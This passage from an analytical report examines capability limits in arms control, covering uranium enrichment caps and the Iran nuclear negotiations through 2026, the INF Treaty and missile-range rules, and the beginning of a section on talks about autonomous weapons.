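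### How much work each level represents

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave each mixture of isotopes a "value" that depends on its share of uranium-235, *x*:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

An even mixture of the two isotopes has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work in a task is the mass of the product times its value, plus the mass of the waste times its value, minus the mass of the original uranium times its value.

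Suppose the engineer wants one kilogram at 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. This takes 218.25 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.25 kilograms of waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural uranium. The work is therefore 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869), or about 193 units.

If the engineer pauses at 3.67 per cent, the kilogram of bomb material requires 26.6 kilograms of this uranium. Making that much takes about 124 units, or 64 per cent of the total. The table repeats the calculation for one bomb's worth, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

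| Enrichment level | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of work already done | Units of work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,070 kg | 0% | 5,360 |
| 1.5% | 2,080 kg | 36% | 3,450 |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 64% | 1,920 |
| 5% | 530 kg | 71% | 1,540 |
| 20% | 127 kg | 90% | 510 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% | 0 |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 when the uranium is enriched to 3.67 per cent, and to four at 20 per cent.

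Given these figures, any single cap looks arbitrary to the country it binds. A country told to stop at 3.67 per cent can ask why it may not go to 5 per cent, which ordinary reactors use and which is only slightly closer to a bomb. Its rivals can reply that even 3.67 per cent allows it nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Both are right, because no point on the scale separates making fuel from making bombs. A cap on the computing power used to train AI is open to a similar complaint.

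A cap on enrichment level also does not limit the size of the plant. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that one large power reactor needs about 109,000 units of work a year. A plant of that size could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or 52 if it started with reactor fuel. Operators in a hurry could reach 85 by wasting more of the uranium-235. A country could therefore obey a strict cap on enrichment level and still be able to build a large arsenal quickly.

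### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no cap

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and requires these countries to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes without discrimination". The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so it sets no limit on how far a country may enrich uranium.

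It would have been hard to persuade countries to accept a cap on enrichment in 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already let five countries keep nuclear weapons while requiring all other members to forgo them, and countries including West Germany and Japan feared that it would also hold back their nuclear industries. Article IV helped to reassure them.

Iran argues that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich. American governments have usually answered that a right to nuclear energy does not include a right to every technology for producing it. Iran's reading of the text is stronger, since Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium and nobody says they are breaking the treaty. But Article IV protects only activities that conform with the ban on acquiring weapons, and Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. The Security Council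 can also impose duties that override a treaty right, as it did in 2006 when it ordered Iran to stop enriching.

A test based on purpose can fail because purposes can change quickly. A country can lawfully build a large enrichment plant, then leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep the plant. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though the bomb used plutonium.

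### Attempts at general rules

The most ambitious proposal came before any of these treaties. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, including enrichment. Countries would run only the safer activities, under licence, and none could veto its own punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

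The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of the American stockpile first. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The two sides disagreed mainly about which would have to trust the other first, which a different technical threshold would not have solved.

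In 1993 the General Assembly called for a more modest treaty, which would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Countries would still have been allowed to enrich uranium for reactors, so this too was a rule about purpose. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but its committee met for only a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 the Conference adopted a work programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan then used the consensus rule to stop the work from starting.

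Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent lead in existing material. The United States, Russia, Britain and France would give up little, because they already hold large stocks and have announced that they no longer produce material for weapons. States could not begin serious negotiations on the proposed treaty because it would have made an existing inequality permanent. This failure fits the hypothesis poorly, since the treaty would not have capped anyone's enrichment technology.

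The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting countries after India's first nuclear test in 1974, adopted guidelines on the sale of enrichment plants. Under these guidelines, the buyer should promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the seller's consent. The guidelines cover only exports, so they do not restrict a country that builds its own plant.

In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the group to go further and refuse enrichment technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Other members disliked a permanent division between countries that could enrich and countries that could not. After seven years of argument, the group agreed in 2011 on criteria that a buyer should meet, such as belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complying with its safeguards, instead of a closed list of countries. It had to word the requirement for stronger inspections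 to accommodate Argentina and Brazil, which had not accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

### What Iran accepted in 2015

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment. Iran refused, and by 2013 it had increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. In November 2013, Iran and the powers negotiating with it said in an interim agreement, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, that a final deal would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". These powers had accepted that Iran would enrich uranium and now had to negotiate how much.

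Iran concluded the final deal in Vienna in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the E3/EU+3). Their *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) combined several limits, each with its own expiry date.

| Limit or inspection measure | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
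| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so the 300-kilogram stockpile held about 203 kilograms of uranium, roughly a quarter of the 740 kilograms needed for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Section 3* gives the same proportion. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly one unit of work a year at best, so 5,060 of them would have needed about a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Iran said its programme was for energy, but these centrifuges could have supplied less than a twentieth of the fuel for one large power reactor.

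Enrichment is also easier to verify than many other capabilities. Iran allowed continuous measurement of enrichment levels, electronic seals on equipment and a long-term IAEA presence. It also agreed to apply the additional protocol and accepted a procedure for settling disputes over access to suspicious sites. If inspectors found uranium enriched to 10 per cent, they could establish a breach without determining its intended use.

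In return, the Security Council, the European Union and the United States agreed to lift their nuclear sanctions, including those on Iranian oil sales and banking, but Iran had to act first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA had certified by January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken out the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

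The deal shows that states can agree on detailed capability limits, but the negotiators deliberately made it an exception. The deal describes Iran's measures as "voluntary" and says that nothing in it should set a precedent for any other state. If Iran carried out the deal successfully, the other parties would eventually treat its programme like that of any other country without nuclear weapons. These terms made the limits a temporary way for Iran to build confidence rather than a permanent lower status. They also avoided suggesting that the other powers might one day have to accept a 3.67 per cent enrichment limit themselves.

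Critics concentrated on the expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that from the eighth year Iran could stockpile more advanced centrifuges and have a "surge capacity" ready when the early limits ended. The agreement partly addressed this by requiring Iran at first to make those machines without rotors and store them under IAEA monitoring. But the critics were right about the expiry dates, because by 2031 Iran could lawfully have enriched above 3.67 per cent in as large a plant as it liked, subject only to inspections and its promise never to build a bomb.

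### The end of the deal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. It started enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) cites IAEA figures for Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025: 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 per cent, 184.1 kilograms up to 20 per cent and 440.9 kilograms up to 60 per cent.

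The last figure is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Starting from 60 per cent, even the small plant that the 2015 deal allowed could enrich enough uranium for each bomb in about ten days, instead of a year. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that it was not doing so.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating.

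Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure from 2015 called snapback. If a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The negotiators had arranged for any permanent member's veto of that vote to restore the sanctions, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran. The sanctions returned in September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, notes that the restored resolutions again require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

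*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know exactly where the fourth plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich, but outsiders now know much less about what remains than they did under the deal.

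### Zero enrichment and the war of 2026

After the strikes, Washington demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether. *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (Shine, 2025) reported in December that Iran refused to reopen talks while that demand stood. The two governments met again early in 2026. At the last round, in Geneva on 26 February, the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium under a deal with no expiry date. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran rejected permanent limits but suggested enriching to only 1.5 per cent or pausing for some years.

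Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports negotiated limits on weapons, describes a fuller version of Iran's offer. After a pause of several years, Iran would enrich uranium to as much as 20 per cent for research reactors, using up to 30 cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges, but would not accumulate enriched gas. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, objected that 20 per cent was more than five times the 2015 limit. Davenport thinks Witkoff focused too much on the enrichment level, because the time Iran would need to make bomb material also depends on its centrifuges and stockpile.

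The arithmetic supports Davenport, but it doesn't make the offer safe. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent is 90 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade, but this matters much less if a country keeps none of it in a form it can enrich further. The centrifuges were arguably a bigger concern than the enrichment level. Thirty cascades would normally hold about 5,000 machines, close to the number in the 2015 deal, but an IR-6 is several times as powerful as the IR-1s used under that deal. Davenport thinks the offer is not restrictive enough, though she also regards it as an opening bid.

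Witkoff offered Iran free reactor fuel instead. By his account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that enrichment was all they wanted. He may be right, since a country that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would refuse the offer. But the United States had abandoned the previous deal and bombed Iran during earlier negotiations, so Iran also had good reason not to depend on American promises of fuel.

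The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum, printed in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Iran repeated in the memorandum that it would not "procure or develop nuclear weapons". The two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but on enrichment itself they agreed only to "discuss the issue". They could settle the rule about purpose at once because it required nothing new of Iran, but they had to postpone the limit on capability.

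By then the two sides were arguing partly about how long Iran would stop enriching uranium. Trump suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). A suspension lets the United States say that enrichment has stopped, while Iran can say that it has not given up its right to enrich.

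Supporters of a permanent ban think that would be a mistake. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, argues that once a country has enrichment plants, whether it goes further depends on a political decision rather than technical ability. FDD (2026) blames the 2013 interim deal for turning a small concession into permanent leverage for Iran. A ban on enrichment, like the total ban on landmines, would also be easier to check than a numerical limit.

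*The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026) replies that a permanent ban is unnecessary and would drive Iran from the talks. Iranian engineers know how to rebuild their centrifuges whatever a treaty requires, so Davenport puts more weight on inspections. The record since 2006 supports her view of what Iran will accept. It is less clear about what would be safe, because Iran did not keep to the 2015 limits long enough to show what it would have done when they expired.

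The fighting resumed about two weeks after the signing, and the 60 days allowed for a final deal ended on 17 August without one. In October Vice President JD Vance asked Iran for a "meaningful" reduction in its capacity to enrich. It was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry said in November that it did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment for a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). On 5 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

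### A different limit for Saudi Arabia

While pressing Iran to stop enriching uranium, the Trump administration negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, Iran's regional rival. It sent the text to Congress on 24 August 2026 for a 90-day review. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) reports that the agreement would open the way to enrichment to just below 20 per cent on Saudi soil. US energy secretary Chris Wright denied that it grants Saudi Arabia enrichment. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, the text commits the United States to support a Saudi decision to develop enrichment and does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the additional protocol.

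Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plants and no stock of 60 per cent uranium, which are reasons to treat it differently from Iran. Still, the difference in treatment makes it harder for Washington to present zero enrichment as a technical necessity. Iran can point out that its rival may get permission to do nine-tenths of the work towards a bomb while Iran would be allowed to do none.

The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium, in an agreement with the United States that American officials came to call the "gold standard". It had no enrichment programme to give up, and it wanted help with its first nuclear power station. The United States also promised that no other country in the Middle East would get better terms, and the Emirates may ask to renegotiate if one does.

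## Limits on missile range

Missile range, like uranium enrichment, is a number that governments can write into an agreement. But one missile can have several ranges, depending on how heavy its warhead is, how steeply it climbs and what fuel it burns. The United States and the Soviet Union still agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their agreement is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis.

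### Why one missile has several ranges

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Its speed when the fuel runs out, *v*, depends on the speed of its exhaust, *u*, and on its mass with fuel, *m₀*, and without it, *m₁*:

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

If we ignore air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth, a missile can fly at most v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops burning and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

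Suppose a missile carries 2,200 kilograms of fuel, weighs 1,000 kilograms without fuel or a warhead, and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With a 1,000-kilogram warhead, it weighs 4,200 kilograms at launch and 2,000 kilograms when the fuel is gone. The table shows what happens when engineers fit a lighter warhead and change nothing else.

| Warhead | Speed when the fuel runs out | Greatest range |
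|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,706 m/s | 297 km |
| 500 kg | 2,077 m/s | 440 km |
| 250 kg | 2,335 m/s | 556 km |

These figures assume a launch angle of 45 degrees, which gives the longest flight. At 70 degrees, the missile with the 500-kilogram warhead would land only 283 kilometres away. A government could therefore test this missile many times without exceeding 300 kilometres, although the missile could fly more than 500.

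The range of cruise missiles is harder to measure. They fly under power like aircraft, can turn in flight, and go farther at some altitudes than at others. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* points out that observers are unlikely to learn a cruise missile's maximum range from a single flight.

The 1987 treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, and a cruise missile's as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. The rule for ballistic missiles was simple to apply but easy to exploit. In May 2012 Russia flew its new RS-26 missile about 5,800 kilometres, then only about 2,050 kilometres in each of its next two tests. The long flight made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, which the treaty allowed. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator,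 had told the Senate in 1988 that one test beyond 5,500 kilometres would be enough. The State Department later added that a missile might still fall under the ban if it made its long flight in a different configuration, such as with fewer warheads, but the department did not say whether Moscow agreed.

### The INF Treaty

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. The Soviet Union rejected this "zero option" and left the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

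The talks resumed in 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that each side could keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe, according to a negotiating history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The following year Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero and offered to give up shorter-range missiles as well.

The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The text, which FAS reproduces, forbids both countries to possess, produce or flight-test the missiles, whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty bans a category of missile, but it defines that category by a capability, range. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, by Bohlen,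 Burns and colleagues.

The INF Treaty was a smaller sacrifice than one would assume from the number of missiles given up, because it left missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft alone. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, told the Senate that other Soviet missiles and aircraft could carry out the SS-20's missions. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed that Moscow could aim its intercontinental missiles at Europe. The treaty was still a much larger sacrifice than the ban on blinding lasers, which no army had used in battle. The Congressional Research Service calls it the first treaty to ban a category of weapon that both countries had already deployed and considered vital. The Soviet Union also gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

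Both governments had strong reasons to agree. The Soviet Union wanted the Pershing IIs removed because they threatened its territory from West Germany. Western governments faced protests against the new missiles, and nearly three million people demonstrated across Europe in October 1983.

### Why zero was easier to check than 100 warheads

Under the Reykjavik ceiling, both countries would have kept some missiles, along with their crews, test flights and factories. An inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was one the Soviet Union could keep. The Americans therefore planned to station inspectors at missile plants to count the missiles that came out.

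The United States scaled back its verification plans once both sides were negotiating to eliminate the missiles entirely. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports that the new proposal allowed far fewer inspections. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokeswoman, said that "the opportunities for illegal missile activities are significantly reduced" when a whole class of missile and its infrastructure are eliminated. As with landmines, a single missile would be enough to prove a violation of a total ban.

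The final treaty kept inspectors at one plant in each country, although Oakley had said that they would no longer need to watch the factories. American inspectors watched the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviet Union assembled an intercontinental missile that it was allowed to keep. One stage of this missile looked like a stage of the SS-20. Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing plant at Magna, Utah. The total ban meant that nobody had to count the forbidden missiles, but inspectors still had to tell them apart from similar legal ones.

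Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each used all 60 of its inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. An American inspection official said, in remarks published by the National Academies Press, that he could inspect only the 133 sites and activities listed in the treaty. Each country relied on satellites and other intelligence to find missiles anywhere else.

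The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after only 13 years. A few years later, Russia began developing the missile that led to the treaty's collapse.

### The dispute over Russia's 9M729

The INF Treaty let both countries test sea- and air-launched missiles from the ground if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to hide a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. It flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight might have been legal for a different kind of missile, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck.

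American intelligence took several years to connect the tests. Russia began them in 2008, and the United States did not publicly accuse it of a violation until July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said analysts had at first thought Russia might be testing a legal missile for ships or aircraft.

Russia denied that the 9M729 existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then denied that it could fly far enough to violate the INF Treaty. On 23 January 2019, Russia showed journalists and military attachés the missile's launch canister. The head of its missile forces, Mikhail Matveyevsky, gave the range as 480 kilometres (TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*), 10 kilometres less than that of the older, slightly shorter 9M728. Russia said that the extra length held a larger warhead and a new guidance system,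 and that the two missiles had the same fuel tank.

American officials stayed away from Russia's display of the 9M729 missile, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range from its canister. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought they owed a better answer. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), he noted Matveyevsky's statement that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty's limit. If that was false, he wrote, the United States should say so directly. The request was reasonable, since the public had seen none of the flight data, but Russia had also refused to answer American questions about the fixed-launcher tests.

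The war in Ukraine produced better evidence. In October 2025 the Ukrainian foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, well over twice the range Russia had declared. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but it can examine the wreckage.

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It objected to rockets used as targets in American missile-defence tests, one of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. This complaint was weak, because the treaty allowed old booster stages to be used for research. Russia also objected to armed drones, and this complaint was stronger, because the treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift, which also describes a drone. The United States replied that, unlike missiles, drones return after a flight.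 This distinction was sensible, but the negotiators had not written it into the treaty.

Russia's most serious complaint concerned the American missile-defence base in Romania. Its Mk-41 launchers are of the same type that ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US military fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from an Mk-41 on land in California. The Pentagon said this launcher was set up differently from those in Romania, but Russian inspectors had never been able to check.

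President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. His main stated reason was Russia's violation, but both countries also objected to a rule that applied only to them. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted the banned missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China.

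Both countries have since deployed missiles that the treaty would have banned. The US Army sent a Tomahawk launcher to the Philippines in April 2024. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had based it on the RS-26, which supports critics' suspicion that the RS-26 was an intermediate-range missile all along. In August 2025, Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

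European governments are now buying them too. In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks from the United States (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the purchase excellent news (Tageblatt, *US-Raketen für Deutschland*, 2026). *This Week in Missiles, 29 October 2026* (Hoffmann, 2026) reports that France is planning a ground-launched ballistic missile, probably for its army.

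### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In April 1987, eight months before the INF Treaty, seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary set of export controls that now has 35 members. Under the MTCR (2017) handbook, members apply the "greatest restraint" to exports of rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because that is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

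Under a South African government regulation that reproduces the rules, officials reviewing an export are also to consider "the ability to trade off range and payload". A seller therefore could not advertise the missile in the table as a 297-kilometre weapon with a one-tonne warhead, because it can also carry 500 kilograms for 440 kilometres.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* says that observers credit the regime with slowing or stopping several missile programmes. But the regime could not stop countries that built missiles themselves or bought them from non-members, as Iran did from North Korea.

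Members also interpret the rules for themselves. The thresholds cover large drones, which were rare in 1987 but are now a major export. In 2018 the United States proposed looser rules for slower drones, but the other members did not agree. In July 2020 it announced it would apply much the same change on its own, treating selected drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, as it does sales of crewed fighter aircraft (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*).

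Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that the new interpretation could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The change has a good technical basis, since a slow drone that returns to base is not much like a ballistic missile. But the United States changed its reading of the rule when it had drones to sell, and other exporters can do the same.

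### Limits on Iraq and South Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forbade Iraq to have ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had just lost the war and had no real choice, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what states will agree to freely. But the case shows how inspectors can enforce a range limit.

In the 1990s the inspectors used proxies for range. They told Iraq to keep its missiles less than 600 millimetres wide, since a wider missile can hold more fuel, and not to use engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq ignored both instructions when it built the al-Samoud 2, which was 760 millimetres wide. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* cites Iraqi records in which the missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in 13 of 40 tests. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the longest flight was 183 kilometres,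 22 per cent over the limit.

Iraqi officials replied that the test missiles had flown too far because they lacked the full weight of a warhead and guidance equipment. In February 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, asked a panel of foreign experts to settle the matter. They simulated the missile's flight using data that Iraq had declared, so they did not have to rely on the disputed tests. The experts unanimously concluded that both versions could exceed 150 kilometres, according to Blix's letter to Iraq, which the American columnist Rich Galen reprinted.

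Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Between 1 and 17 March, Iraq destroyed 72 of the missiles and 47 warheads under UN supervision, according to the IAEA (2003). The American-led invasion began three days later, before the work was finished.

In 1979 South Korea agreed with its ally the United States to build no ballistic missile with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms. In return it received American missile technology. The United States hoped the agreement would prevent an arms race between South and North Korea. Like Iran's enrichment limits of 2015, these limits applied to one country only.

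North Korea had made no such promise, and the two allies relaxed the guidelines as its missiles improved. Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* lists the main changes.

| Year | Range limit | Payload limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | None |
| 2021 | None | None |

The 2001 limit matched the MTCR's threshold, and South Korea joined the regime that year as a condition of the change (NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*). The 2012 revision followed North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island. It also let South Korea put heavier warheads on shorter-range missiles, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Domestic Goals Override Foreign Policy Headwinds*. That concession also mattered for range, because a missile that can carry a heavy warhead a short distance can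 carry a light one much farther.

*U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) reports that President Biden and President Moon Jae-in ended the guidelines on 21 May 2021, a step Seoul had long sought. South Korea had kept some limit for 42 years, partly because it depended on American protection. But whenever the limit seriously restricted what South Korea wanted to build, the two governments raised it.

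### Attempts at a rule for every country

Iran, which has never belonged to the MTCR, persuaded the UN General Assembly to study missiles "in all their aspects", but none of the three panels of government experts that did so recommended a limit on range. The first reported in 2002 that no universal treaty or norm dealt specifically with missiles, but did not propose one. The second failed to agree on a report in 2004. The third reached consensus in 2008 by mostly just describing the problem and encouraging further discussion.

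MTCR members had meanwhile drafted a code of their own and opened it to every country. Governments launched it in November 2002 as the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, and more than 140 have now joined. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance and to publish a yearly outline of their programmes. They also promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing and testing ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The code is not legally binding, does not cover cruise missiles and sets no range limit, so a country can build a missile of any range and remain a member. Even so, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out.

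Many governments object that range limits protect the countries that already have long-range missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, describes the MTCR as a "cartel" of states able to make advanced missile technology. Several members own missiles that can cross oceans, yet they refuse to sell others a missile that can fly 300 kilometres. The regime also restricts sales of space rockets because their engines can launch warheads as well as satellites. A country that starts a space programme late may therefore have to develop its own rockets.

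Supporters can reply that the spread of missiles to more countries makes everyone less safe, including the countries that cannot buy them. This is probably true, but it does not explain why the present owners should keep theirs. A universal limit of 300 kilometres would address the charge of unfairness, but the nuclear powers would have to give up most of the missiles they rely on for deterrence.

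The INF Treaty avoided this objection because both parties gave up the same missiles. But it created a different inequality, between the two parties and everyone else. By 2014, according to a Russian official, almost 30 countries had missiles of the kind the treaty banned. In 2007 Russia proposed opening the treaty to other countries, and the United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but none joined. The limit would have weakened them far more than it weakened the United States and Russia, which could still reach any target with intercontinental missiles. India and Pakistan, for example, relied on missiles within the banned range to deter each other.

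## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks on a contested category

Autonomy, a weapon's ability to choose and attack targets without a person's help, has no unit of measurement comparable to kilometres for a missile's range. Members of the CCW have discussed since 2013 whether to restrict autonomous weapons, and the idea has wide humanitarian support. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, described the targeting of people by machines as "a moral red line" that the world was close to crossing (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). Yet in November 2026 states could not even agree to negotiate, which suggests that they do not readily forbid a use of technology just because many people find it repugnant.

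### A capability, a category or a use

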